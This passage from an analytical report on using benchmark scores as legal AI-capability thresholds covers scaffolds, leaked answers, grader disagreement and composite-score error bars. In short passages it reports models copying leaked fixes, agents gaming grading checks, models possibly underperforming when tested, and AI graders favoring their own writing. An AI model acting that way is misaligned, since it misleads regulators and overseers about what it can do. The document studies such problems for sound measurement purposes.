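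Whether any of this counts as error depends on what the tester is trying to measure. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends using several scaffolds to assess the model itself. If the tester is assessing a product that combines a model with a particular scaffold, the scaffold is part of what is being measured. A legal duty that applies to "a model" seems to call for several scaffolds, but a model can't perform an agent task without a scaffold.

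### Time spent improving the set-up

Testers can keep working on a scaffold for weeks, and the work can raise a model's score. *StarHarness* (2026) describes a scaffold that its developers improved automatically using GPT-5.4 and then applied, unchanged, to other models. On a set of IT tasks, GPT-5.4-mini's score rose from 33.1% to 79.4%. Across all the models and tests, the gains ranged from 11 to 46 percentage points. The scores cover whole benchmarks, so they may include tasks the developers used to improve the scaffold.

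*Self-Harness* (2026) addresses that concern by holding out some command-line tasks. Automatically improving the scaffold raised GLM-5's score on those tasks from 42.9% to 57.1%, so most of the benefit can't have come from fitting the scaffold to particular questions.

This kind of search doesn't always improve scores. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) reports ten rounds of it for a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which started at 70.8% with a standard scaffold. No candidate beat that score, which the paper attributes to stronger models needing less scaffolding. The smaller gains for GPT-5.5 in *StarHarness* fit that explanation, but Starace predicted the same pattern and didn't find it. On GAIA's harder tasks, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models often made better use of very large budgets. A regulator therefore can't assume that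 under-elicitation will fade as models improve.

### Why a score is often closer to a lower bound

A poor set-up can easily make a model fail a problem it could have solved, because the model may run out of tokens, lack a tool or stop too early. Even an excellent set-up can't get a model to solve a problem that is beyond it, so a failure is weaker evidence about capability than a success. If the law defines capability as the best score a model can reach with a reasonable set-up, the score from any one set-up will be at or below that level, apart from luck and leaked answers. McFadyen and colleagues call some low scores "budget-censored lower bounds", meaning that the budget ran out before the model's performance had leveled off.

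This reasoning is less convincing if the law is about ordinary use. A test with ten million tokens per task and a specialist scaffold could overstate what most customers get. Treating the score as a lower bound makes more sense for dangerous abilities, because one well-equipped user may be enough to do harm.

Heavy elicitation also biases results upward when the tester reports the best score from many set-ups. If a tester tries ten equally good set-ups and each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. The tester can avoid this by choosing the set-up on one group of questions and reporting its score on another.

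### Leaked answers

Contamination, or a model's prior exposure to test questions or answers, raises scores. It can happen in training. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's technical report as confirming that GPT-4's training included data from two mathematics benchmarks. Contamination can also come from the test set-up. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports that other researchers found that one official scaffold for a customer-service test gave the model worked examples that overlapped with the test.

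Sun and colleagues measured how much access to leaked answers during a test can affect scores. In SWE-Bench Pro, the model has to repair real software, but the project files include a history that can contain the correct repair. GPT-5.6-sol looked up the repair on 15.9% of tasks at the low reasoning setting and on 75.0% at the highest. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, all eight models scored 11 to 30 points lower at their highest settings. The individual drops are rough because the test had only 44 tasks and the researchers ran each once, and three of the eight drops could be due to chance.

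The leak also made extra reasoning look more useful than it was. In the original test, GPT-5.6-sol scored 61.4% at the low reasoning setting and 77.3% at the highest. In the corrected test, it scored 59.1% at both. A tester who saw only the original results would have concluded that the highest setting revealed 16 points of hidden ability, when much of the gain probably came from copying.

Agents can also exploit a flaw in the grading software, such as by writing a program that passes the checks without doing the job. METR has a language model scan every run for cheating, and a person then reviews the suspicious ones. So a score is a safe lower bound only if someone has checked how the model got it.

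Rewording test questions helps against memorized answers, but it can change what the questions test. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety index that runs published questions but leaves the results out of its total, because models may have memorized the questions. The total uses altered versions instead. A person compared a sample of these with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm.

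### What the error bars leave out

An ordinary error bar doesn't include the effects of prompts, tools or testing effort when these stay the same throughout a test, because testers calculate it from the variation between runs or questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes the repeatability of a result, which testers check by repeating the same prompt, from the robustness of the measurement procedure, which they check by changing the wording or settings.

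Sun and colleagues' 95% interval for GPT-5.6-luna on the science questions runs from 58% to 70% with reasoning off, and from 86% to 94% with reasoning at its highest setting. Each interval is right for its own setting, but they are 16 points apart. If a law set a threshold of 80% on this test, the first result would seem to show conclusively that the model was below it, and the second that the model was above it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about capability that omits the set-up is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

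The error is also lopsided. Suppose the threshold is 80 and a model scores 75 with a standard error of 2 points. The usual band runs from 71 to 79, which puts the model below the threshold. If a better set-up could add up to 10 points, the range becomes 71 to 89. If leaked answers could also have inflated the score by up to 3 points, it becomes 68 to 89. Widening the original band equally on both sides would misrepresent this, because the range extends 14 points above the score and 7 below it.

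### What a developer stands to gain

Today, developers mostly want high scores. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, compares the scores that companies publish with results from outside scaffolds. On a software repair test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% in Anthropic's published result and 77.6% with an outside scaffold. For recent Claude and Gemini models, the company's figure is typically 2 to 4 points higher, which the survey attributes to scaffold choices.

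A legal trigger would give a developer near the threshold a reason to want a low score. Without falsifying anything, the developer could test with modest reasoning and a plain scaffold, and stop improving the set-up once the score reached 79. An inspector would find it hard to prove that another month of work would have added a point. *Format Sensitivity Index* warns that people could use its method to search for answer formats that inflate a score, and the same search could find formats that lower one. Models may also recognize that they are being tested, or underperform, which would lower a score without any decision by the developer.

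Developers also have a reputational reason to report high scores, since customers and investors compare them and a developer with a poor score may lose business. This discourages underreporting only if the developer has to give the regulator the same score it advertises. Otherwise, it could advertise 90% at the highest reasoning setting and send the regulator 64% with reasoning off, and both would be true. A statute could prevent this by counting any higher score that the developer publishes, or by requiring tests at the strongest setting it sells. The developer might then publish fewer scores. The statute could also require the developer to disclose how much elicitation it did. Starace notes that METR reported spending two to three engineer-weeks on scaffolds for two models and less on the others.

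### The case for and against a standard protocol

The obvious remedy is a standard protocol that fixes the prompts, reasoning setting, token budget, tools and number of attempts. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes locking the scaffold in this way. A fixed protocol would make scores more comparable, leave a developer much less room to choose a weak set-up, and give a court something definite to check. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that tests for safety thresholds use the same protocol and range of budgets for every model, or explicitly account for the differences.

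The main objection to a standard protocol is that it may understate the capability users later get from a model. A regulator that had fixed the baseline scaffold in *StarHarness* would have recorded 33% for a model that reached 79% with a better scaffold. A standard protocol makes scores comparable, which is enough for ranking models, but a legal threshold is supposed to correspond to an actual level of ability.

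Testing every model with the same set-up doesn't necessarily treat them equally. METR's preliminary results suggest that Claude Opus 4.5 does better with the simple loop, and GPT-5 with a more elaborate scaffold that proposes and rates several actions before each step. Either choice by a regulator would probably favor one company's model. Reasoning settings are also hard to standardize. Some of the models that Sun and colleagues tested offer five or more levels, while GLM-5.2 offers only "high" and "max" when reasoning is on.

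Testing protocols also become outdated. When METR introduced its new task set in January 2026, it also changed its testing software, and it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured earlier. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some would have needed significant changes to the scaffold. A regulator that updated its protocol every year would also have trouble retesting older models, and might be unable to say whether a model that scored 78 last year was above or below this year's threshold. If it never updated the protocol, scores would increasingly understate what users can do with the models.

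Hendrycks and colleagues list tasks in their definition instead of fixing a test protocol, and they let testers add the best evaluations available at the time. A test built this way should stay useful for longer and is harder to leak, but a statute would still have to specify whose result counts when testers use different procedures.

Combining the two approaches would probably work better than using either alone. The regulator could run a fixed protocol on every model, for comparison, and then allow a set amount of money and staff time for raising the score by any legitimate means. It would choose the best set-up on practice questions and take the official score from fresh ones, so that lucky runs and tuning to particular questions wouldn't count. *Self-Harness* kept some tasks back in a similar way. The difference between the two scores would show how much the fixed protocol missed, though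 only as much as the allotted money and staff time could uncover.

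## How much depends on who marks the answers?

Even after a tester has fixed the prompts, tools and budget, the AGI score depends a lot on who marks the model's work. Many points depend on whether a grader thinks that a voice sounds natural or that a picture matches its description, so two competent graders can watch the same model do the same tasks and report different totals. The choice of grader hardly matters on a test where every question has one right answer and the answer key is correct.

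### Where the AGI score needs judgment

Hendrycks and colleagues call their definition "not an automatic evaluation nor a dataset". They often suggest a pass mark, but they accept that some descriptions are more precise than others, so "different people could issue their own estimates", and readers can decide whether a grader was reasonable. Researchers can publish competing scores and argue about them, but a law with a threshold of 80 requires a single score.

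Scorer discretion is a grader's freedom to award or withhold credit within the rules of the test. Some items leave very little. For example, a model earns the point for adaptation by making fewer than 15 errors on a card-sorting test. Four other items, together worth 13 of the 100 points, leave much more.

Writing is worth three points, one each for sentences, paragraphs and essays. A model gets all three if it scores at least 4 out of 6 on essay prompts from the GRE, an entrance exam for US graduate schools. One sample task is to argue for or against making remote work the default for office jobs. A grader who values clear organization might give a tidy but predictable essay a 4, while one who wants original arguments might give it a 3. A model that scores below 4 could still earn points for its sentences and paragraphs, but neither has its own pass mark.

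**Voice.** A model gets two points for speech that sounds "natural and not robotic" and one for holding a conversation without long delays or too many interruptions. Neither criterion has a numerical standard, so graders might disagree about whether a two-second pause is thoughtful or awkward. GPT-5 got two of the three points, so it presumably lost the one for conversation.

A model gets one point each for being "proficient" at generating simple pictures, complicated pictures and short videos. The complicated pictures include a horse with eight legs, a labeled diagram of an elephant and a volume knob that goes from 1 to 11. There is no rule for how many of these a model must get right, or in how many attempts. If a model draws the horse correctly seven times out of ten, a grader could reasonably award or withhold the point.

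**Hallucination.** This four-point item requires a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A grader has to decide whether to calculate that rate over all the questions or only those the model answers, even though the numerical threshold makes the item look more objective. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions, declines to answer 660, gets 300 right and gets 40 wrong. It hallucinated on 4% of all the questions, which passes, but on about 12% of those it answered, which fails. A grader also has to decide whether "I think it was 1962, but I'm not sure" counts as a wrong answer or a refusal to guess.

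Small disagreements between graders can change a score by more than one point. Visual perception has five parts: recognizing images, captioning images, spotting oddities in images, captioning video clips, and spotting oddities in video clips. A model gets two points if it is proficient at one part and four if it is proficient at all five. So if a model clearly passes the other four parts, a grader's opinion of its video captions could change its score by two points.

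Even the items with numeric cutoffs leave the grader some discretion. A score above 95% on a well-known set of school arithmetic problems earns both arithmetic points, "subject to memorization and robustness checks", which Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify for this item. If a model scores 96% on the original problems and 91% after a grader rewords them, the grader has to decide whether that drop is large enough to withhold the points.

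Other items compare the model with people. Retrieval fluency, for example, requires a model to do at least as well as a typical well-educated adult on tasks such as listing uses for a pencil in one minute. The comparison can consider originality as well as quantity. A grader has to decide whether poking a hole in paper and poking a hole in soil count as one use or two, and needs a figure for how well the typical adult does.

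Outsiders can't fully repeat the induction test, which is worth four points. The test-taker completes patterns in visual puzzles, and Hendrycks and colleagues keep their two sets of puzzles private. This is a sensible defense against leaked answers, but it forces an independent grader to use different puzzles.

An online reader's informal trial shows this discretion in practice. One point is for watching a film of up to three hours and answering questions about it. The reader put the four sample questions to a DeepSeek model three times each, without showing it the films or letting it search the web. The model got a question about the height of a character in *Avengers: Infinity War* right twice and a question about *Wicked* wrong every time. On the *Star Wars* question, it assumed the reader meant a different film in the series but corrected itself after a clarification. The reader noted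 that this could count as either zero or three out of three. On the last question, it named the right character but the wrong animal.

This is one person's experience with a handful of runs, so it is weak evidence about DeepSeek's abilities. Under the paper's rule, a model that can't process the film doesn't get the point, however well it guesses. But a grader who looked only at the answers might have given DeepSeek some credit.

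### Why GPT-5's score fell from 58% to 57%

GPT-5's published score has already fallen by a point, though apparently nobody regraded the model. In an October 2025 version of the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues gave it 58%, including five points for working memory. But that version's detailed results show two points for text, none for sound, one for images and one for combining the senses, which add up to four. The current version gives GPT-5 four points for working memory and 57% overall, with its other sub-scores unchanged. Most likely, someone corrected an adding or copying error.

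*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) quotes the total of 58%, but the sub-scores in its appendix also give GPT-5 four points for working memory. The error was easy to miss because the two figures appeared in different tables. If a law had set its threshold at 58, the error would have triggered it falsely. A regulator could prevent most such errors by publishing every sub-score and having a second person check the sum, but disputes about whether a voice sounds robotic are harder to settle.

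How much a grader's decision matters also depends on how the law combines the points, as Fourati's proposal shows. He objects that a simple average lets strength in some abilities hide complete failure in another. His alternative averages the ten ability scores in a range of ways, from the ordinary mean to the harmonic mean, which is very low if any one score is close to zero. GPT-5 gets 24% on this measure, largely because it scored zero for long-term memory storage.

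If a generous grader gave GPT-5 one point out of ten for memory storage instead of zero, its ordinary total would rise by one point, but its score on Fourati's formula would roughly double, from 24% to about 49%. The jump is large because the formula counts a zero as one in a million, and 10% is 100,000 times that. His measure deals with the amnesia problem that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, but it would make the score depend very heavily on whoever marks a model's weakest ability.

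### How to measure agreement between graders

The simplest way to compare two graders is to have them mark the same work and count how often they agree. This raw agreement can be misleading, because graders who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they pay no attention to the work. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

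A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the graders agree no more often than chance would predict.

Suppose graders A and B each mark the same 100 images, and each passes 80 of them. They agree on 80 images, passing 70 and failing 10. If they had decided independently, they would on average both have passed 64% of the images (0.8 × 0.8) and both have failed 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and kappa, which corrects for it, is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

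Kappa also has a weakness when a law depends on a threshold. The first pair in the table below is the one just described. In the second pair, grader B is stricter, failing 20 images that A passes and passing none that A fails.

| | Noisy pair | Lenient A, strict B |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 70 | 60 |
| Only A passes | 10 | 20 |
| Only B passes | 10 | 0 |
| Both fail | 10 | 20 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
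| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Score from A | 80 | 80 |
| Score from B | 80 | 60 |

The lenient and strict graders have a higher kappa than the two noisy graders, but their scores are 20 points apart. If the threshold were 70, both noisy graders would score the model above it, while with the other pair, whether legal duties applied would depend on which grader was used.

A noisy grader produces mostly random error, which tends to cancel out over many answers. A consistently strict or lenient grader produces systematic error, and marking more answers doesn't reduce it. But this error is easier to detect and correct, because a regulator could have every grader mark some of the same work, compare their average scores and adjust for the difference. The regulator should therefore report each grader's average as well as kappa.

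The noise also cancels out less in the AGI score than on a test with hundreds of questions, because a grader may make only one decision about each sub-score. One mistake about hallucination lowers the score by four points, and there may not be enough mistakes in the other direction to offset it.

### How often experts and AI graders agree

Experts often disagree about open-ended work. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests models on professional tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or preparing an engineering design. Experts from the relevant occupation compare two pieces of work without being told which came from a model. Human experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI also built an automatic grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

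If the graders preferred each side about half the time, they would agree 50% of the time by chance. On that assumption, 71% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42, and 66% to about 0.32. *GDPval*'s overall results can still be reliable because they average many comparisons, but one expert's opinion of one piece of work would be a poor basis for a legal duty.

The automatic grader agrees with the experts almost as often as they agree with one another, so it may be almost as good as an expert at picking the better of two documents. But an agreement rate doesn't show whether the disagreements are random. If human experts disagree because the choice is close, their errors will mostly cancel out, whereas an AI grader biased toward long answers will favor the same models every time.

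Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that language models tended to rate their own summaries above those written by other models and by people. The better a model was at recognizing its own writing, the stronger this preference was. A regulator that used one company's model to grade every company's models would risk giving that company higher scores, which are a disadvantage near a legal threshold.

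AI graders also have advantages. They are cheap enough to mark every answer several times, and a regulator can use the same version and instructions for every model. Artificial Analysis uses a language model to make the comparisons in its version of *GDPval*, so it can test new models without recruiting experts from dozens of occupations each time. But scores can change when a tester replaces its AI grader, even if the models being tested haven't changed. A statute that allowed AI grading would therefore need to specify the grader's version and require testers to re-mark old answers after an upgrade.

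### When the answer key is wrong

Fixed answers remove most disagreements between graders, but every grader who uses a faulty key will make the same mistakes, and even the experts who check keys don't fully agree. In 2025, the research organization FutureHouse estimated that published evidence conflicted with 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The exam's makers later reviewed questions in similar fields and estimated that about 18% had problems.

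Errors in an answer key tend to lower the scores of strong models most. Suppose 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, and a model gets no credit on those questions unless it gives the same wrong answer. A model that answers half the questions correctly loses about 5 points, from 50% to 45%, while one that answers all of them correctly loses 10. The scoring error is therefore largest for the models most likely to be near a high threshold.

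Errors in the answer key could affect the AGI score directly. Its pass mark for geometry is above 95% on a standard set of problems. If more than 5% of the answers in the key were wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would fail. OpenAI estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions have errors. A model that answered every question correctly could therefore appear to hallucinate about 3% of the time, which would account for more than half of the 5% allowance on an item worth four points.

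As models become better than the people who write the answer keys, more errors in the keys should come to light. If a model does 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics and three of its answers differ from the key, the researchers might rework those three problems and find that the model was right. Each such correction would raise the model's score by two percentage points.

Testers usually find grading errors by looking at surprising failures, as METR did when its scoring code rejected correct answers because of stray spaces. This is efficient, but the corrections can only raise a model's score. A model may also get credit for a wrong answer that matches a mistake in the answer key, especially if it learned that answer in training. A regulator should therefore check a random sample of passes as well. It should also expect a developer just above the threshold to look hard for undeserved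 passes, and a developer just below it to leave mistaken failures uncorrected.

### The case for letting graders use judgment

Hendrycks and colleagues define tasks and leave the choice of tests to the tester. They do this because, they argue, automatic tests usually cover an ability inadequately, so a model can do well on a dataset without having the ability the dataset is supposed to represent.

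The examples above support letting graders use judgment. If a model answers a physics question correctly but the answer key is wrong, someone has to use judgment to notice the error. A grader also needs judgment to deny credit to a model that answers questions about a film it hasn't watched. A rule that no one could depart from would produce the wrong result in both cases.

The objection is that the law should be predictable. A developer should be able to tell before release whether its model will trigger an audit or a licensing requirement. It can run a fixed test itself, but it can't know whether a particular official will find its model's voice robotic. A court reviewing the decision would also have little to check if the rule required only that the grader be reasonable, since two reasonable graders could reach opposite results. And graders who know that one more point will trigger expensive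 duties may be influenced by that, even if they try not to be.

For a legal trigger, the objection seems stronger for marking, while Hendrycks and colleagues' argument seems stronger for test design. Each year, experts could use their judgment to choose the tasks, set the pass marks and check the answer key, all before seeing any model's answers. Graders would then have to follow those rules unless the key contained a demonstrable error or there was evidence that the model had cheated, and they would have to give written reasons for any exception. Some unusual abilities would still get no credit until the next edition, but developers would know the rules in advance.

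### What rubrics, blind marking and panels achieve

A rubric breaks a broad judgment, such as whether a model is proficient at drawing complicated pictures, into smaller ones. Graders could check whether the horse has exactly eight legs, whether the knob shows every number from 1 to 11, and whether each label on the elephant points to the right part. The rubric could also require the model to succeed in at least eight of ten attempts. Graders will have much less to disagree about, though they may still disagree about details such as a badly drawn leg.

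The best evidence comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical conversations, for which 262 physicians helped write detailed grading criteria. OpenAI had both GPT-4.1 and physicians judge whether answers met certain criteria, then compared their decisions. In five of seven subject areas, GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians more than the average physician did. The AI grader did better here than in *GDPval*, but the detailed criteria may not be the only reason, because the two tests differ in many other ways.

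Rubrics can also make graders agree on scores that don't reflect the quality of the work. A rubric for essays could count arguments, examples and spelling mistakes, and two graders would probably give nearly the same score. But a dull essay with three arguments and no mistakes might beat a brilliant one with a single argument. Before relying on a rubric, a regulator should check that its scores match what experts think of the work as a whole.

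Blind marking keeps graders from favoring or punishing a company they recognize. *GDPval* used it, and a regulator could do the same by mixing answers from several models with answers from people. Its protection is limited because removing a model's name doesn't remove its style, and AI graders have been found to favor their own writing. A regulator should also hide the running total, so that graders aren't influenced by knowing that one more point would take a model from 79 to 80.

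A panel mainly reduces noise. Suppose each grader makes the right decision on a pass-or-fail item 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three graders will be right about 90% of the time, and a majority of five about 94%. Each extra grader adds cost, so it makes sense to use a larger panel only where the first graders disagree. The GRE has long used a version of this for essays. A person and a computer program each score the essay, and a second person marks it if the two scores are too far apart.

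Panels do much less to correct shared strictness. If the same instructor trained all the graders to call any pause a long delay, they will agree with one another and all be wrong. To detect this, a regulator could slip in recordings that an outside group has already marked. Reusing those recordings every year would also show whether the graders were becoming stricter or more lenient.

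## How wide is the uncertainty band around the total?

A composite score has an uncertainty band of perhaps three to five points on each side if the errors in its parts are unrelated. If the errors share a cause, such as one strict grader, the band can extend ten points or more, because adding up many parts cancels unrelated errors but not an error that affects every part in the same direction.

### How errors in the parts combine

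Suppose that a total adds up n parts, where part i has weight wᵢ and standard error sᵢ. If the errors are independent, then:

Variance of the total = w₁²s₁² + w₂²s₂² + … + wₙ²sₙ²

The standard error of the total is the square root of its variance. If there are ten abilities, each scored out of 100 with a standard error of 5 points and a weight of 10%, each adds 0.1² × 5², or 0.25, to the variance. Together they add 2.5, so the total has a standard error of 1.6 points. This is less than a third of the error in any one ability, because scores that come out too high partly offset scores that come out too low.

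If the errors tend to move together, each pair of parts adds a further term, its covariance:

Extra variance for each pair = 2 × wᵢ × wⱼ × rᵢⱼ × sᵢ × sⱼ

Here rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors for abilities i and j. Ten abilities make 45 pairs. If every correlation is 0.3, each pair adds 0.15 to the variance, which rises from 2.5 to 9.25. The standard error then rises from 1.6 to 3.0 points.

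| Number of equally weighted parts | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 5.0 |

A correlation of 0.3 means, in effect, that 30% of each part's error variance comes from a cause common to all the parts. Averaging removes the other 70%, but the shared portion has a standard error of 2.7 points however many parts there are.

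Shared causes are common in AI testing because a tester usually runs every test with the same reasoning setting and similar software, and often uses the same AI graders for several of them. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the grader models for its Intelligence Index in August, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same. A rise like that could push a model over a fixed legal threshold.

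Errors can also move in opposite directions. A setting that makes a model reason longer may raise its mathematics score and lower its speed score. The covariance is then negative, and the total is more precise than the formula for independent errors implies.

### What happens when testers assume independence

Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, measured how ignoring covariance affects the accuracy of confidence intervals. Their composite rates prediction models on accuracy, explainability and robustness, so it isn't a capability score, but its three parts also come from the same test data. They ran nine simulated scenarios, 1,000 times each, in which they knew the true score. Intervals that allowed for covariance contained the true score 94.1% to 97.1% of the time. Nominal 95% intervals that assumed independence contained it 80.2%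 to 99.8% of the time. They were too narrow when the correlations were positive and too wide when they were negative.

In the worst scenario, the interval missed the true score about one time in five instead of one in twenty. The effect was much smaller on a real set of credit records, where assuming independence changed the width of the interval by about 3% at most. It was larger when Sokolov and colleagues multiplied the scores of two models they had tested on the same 300 records. The two scores had a correlation of 0.71. The correct interval ran from 0.787 to 0.867, but assuming independence gave 0.796 to 0.857. With a threshold of 0.79, only the interval that assumed independence would show a clear pass.

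Shared errors also make large tests look more precise than they are. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) examined three AI models' judgments of 141 responses to a safety test. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and judges' disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 17%. In this application and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. In Messing's simulations, the usual intervals missed the true value more often as the test grew, because they kept narrowing while the shared error stayed the same. The corrected intervals treat the judges as a sample from a wider group, so they would be too wide for a law that named a fixed panel of judges.

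On the safety test, Messing projects that using three judges and three versions of the prompt, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49%. But AI judges make many of the same mistakes, so adding judges helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth only 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. A majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if the errors had been independent, and almost exactly as often as the best single judge. The correlation may be different for marking essays or drawings, but a regulator can't assume that it is zero.

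### A composite score for EU law

In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose a composite measure for identifying the "high-impact capabilities" that Article 51 of the AI Act doesn't define numerically. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the report in October 2025 as the work of outside experts, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

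The method applies principal component analysis to a table of models' test scores, to find the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. Hobbhahn and colleagues treat this sum as a measure of general capability. They tried the method on 33 models and four tests: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), GPQA-diamond (difficult science questions), MATH-level-5 (hard mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The sum explained 69% of the variation. Each score enters the sum as a fraction between 0 and 1, and the weights are 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval. Subtracting 5.25 from the weighted sum gives the model's total.

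The threshold is the score of a reference model that the regulator regards as borderline. The report illustrates this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. Because the printed formula is rounded, a company that enters GPT-4o's published test results gets 0.98, which is below the threshold that GPT-4o is supposed to define. A statute would have to print the formula with more decimal places.

Under the test protocol, the tester asks the model to reason step by step, gives it no worked examples and sets the temperature to 1. MMLU-Pro needs one run, and the score on each of the other three tests is the average of three runs. The full proposal would add small sets of software and machine-learning tasks, for which the model would get a command line, Python and an editing tool. The report suggests 50 tasks for the software test, a size at which the standard error can be as high as 7 points, twice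 that of GPQA-diamond. The addition would therefore broaden the composite but could also make it noisier.

To save money, the report suggests testing in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would be excluded first. The next cutoffs are 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5, and only the remaining models would get a total. These percentages are illustrative, but each cutoff is another threshold with its own error. GPT-4o scored 43.9% and 47.6% on the second-stage tests. If missing either cutoff excluded a model, GPT-4o would be excluded about one time in six on a single run with fresh questions.

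The report also offers a simpler version, a plain average of the four tests. Under either version, an expert group could help choose tests that are public, affordable, general and not yet too easy. The regulator would also update the tests and the threshold every six months. Companies would not be allowed to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower their scores. If the regulator used the method a company claimed to have used and got a substantially better result, the regulator's result would count.

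### The standard error of the EU score

The number of questions in each test is enough to estimate a rough standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* lists 164 questions for HumanEval. In their published versions, GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, MATH-level-5 has 1,324 and MMLU-Pro has 12,032. The table treats each of GPT-4o's answers as an independent draw. The fifth column is the standard error, as a fraction, multiplied by the test's weight.

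| Test | Questions | GPT-4o's score | Standard error (points) | Error in the total | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 73.5% | 0.4 | 0.010 | 0.7% |
| GPQA-diamond | 198 | 43.9% | 3.5 | 0.115 | 80.5% |
| MATH-level-5 | 1,324 | 47.6% | 1.4 | 0.032 | 6.0% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 90.2% | 2.3 | 0.046 | 12.8% |
| **Total** | | | | **0.13** | **100%** |

On a plain average of the four tests, this would be about 1.1 percentage points. GPQA-diamond produces most of the error because it has few questions, a heavy weight, and a score near 50%, where random variation is largest. Quadrupling the number of GPQA-diamond questions would cut the standard error of the total from 0.13 to 0.08, while adding questions to MMLU-Pro would make almost no difference.

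The standard error is 0.13, so the 95% band extends about 0.26 on each side of a model's total. The bands of four of the other 32 models include GPT-4o's score of 0.99. The table shows these four and the nearest model on either side.

| Model | Score | 95% band | Straddles 0.99? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.34 | 1.07 to 1.60 | No |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.11 | 0.85 to 1.37 | Yes |
| Mistral Large | 0.94 | 0.69 to 1.20 | Yes |
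| GPT-4o mini | 0.80 | 0.54 to 1.05 | Yes |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.74 | 0.48 to 1.00 | Yes, barely |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.52 | 0.27 to 0.78 | No |

The staged approach would remove GPT-4o mini, whose 63.2% on MMLU-Pro is well below the first cutoff, but it wouldn't help with the other three.

These bands are for a single run and for ability in the wider field. The trial scores seem to come from single runs, because nearly all the GPQA-diamond results and all the HumanEval results correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 198 and 164. The protocol's three runs would narrow the bands. If the models are about as consistent as the one in the earlier example with 200 questions, the standard error for ability in the wider field would fall to 0.11, and three models' bands would straddle the threshold. The standard error for performance on these exact questions would fall to 0.05, and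 only Mistral Large's band would straddle the threshold.

### Why stable rankings don't settle the matter

Hobbhahn and colleagues also tested their method and concluded that it was robust enough for all practical purposes. They added random noise to the test scores, removed tests and removed models, each time comparing the new ranking with the original using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Removing one test gave a tau of 0.91 to 0.93, and removing two gave 0.80 to 0.88. Even when they fitted the method to only three of the 33 models, tau averaged 0.81.

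These results are good evidence that the method can tell strong models from weak ones. But tau is calculated over all 33 models, whose scores range from about −4 to 3, and most of them are far from the threshold. The smallest amount of noise had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points on each test, which adds error with a standard deviation of 0.13 to the total, the same as the standard error above. With that noise, tau was 0.97, meaning that only nine of the 528 pairs of models changed order. Yet with the same error, a model with a true score of 0.94, the same as Mistral Large's measured score, would fall on the wrong side of the threshold about 35% of the time.

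The report describes this noise as large, and probably much larger than the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt. But the robustness check began with only 2.5 points of noise, which is less than the standard error of GPQA-diamond alone.

A standard error also doesn't show whether a test is broken. In the trial, DeepSeek-R1 scored −2.66, near the bottom of the table, because it kept running out of tokens before it could answer. Its uncertainty band would have been far below the threshold, even though the older DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.83. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, also got a higher mathematics score than OpenAI's o1-preview, which is hard to believe. The report calls the trial a proof of concept with known failures and says a real version would have to be much more rigorous.

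### When the threshold is another model's score

The threshold of 0.99, treated so far as exact, is GPT-4o's measured score and also has a standard error of 0.13. If the law means "at least as capable as GPT-4o", the relevant quantity is the gap between two uncertain scores. When the two models answer different questions, the standard error of that gap is √(0.13² + 0.13²), or about 0.18.

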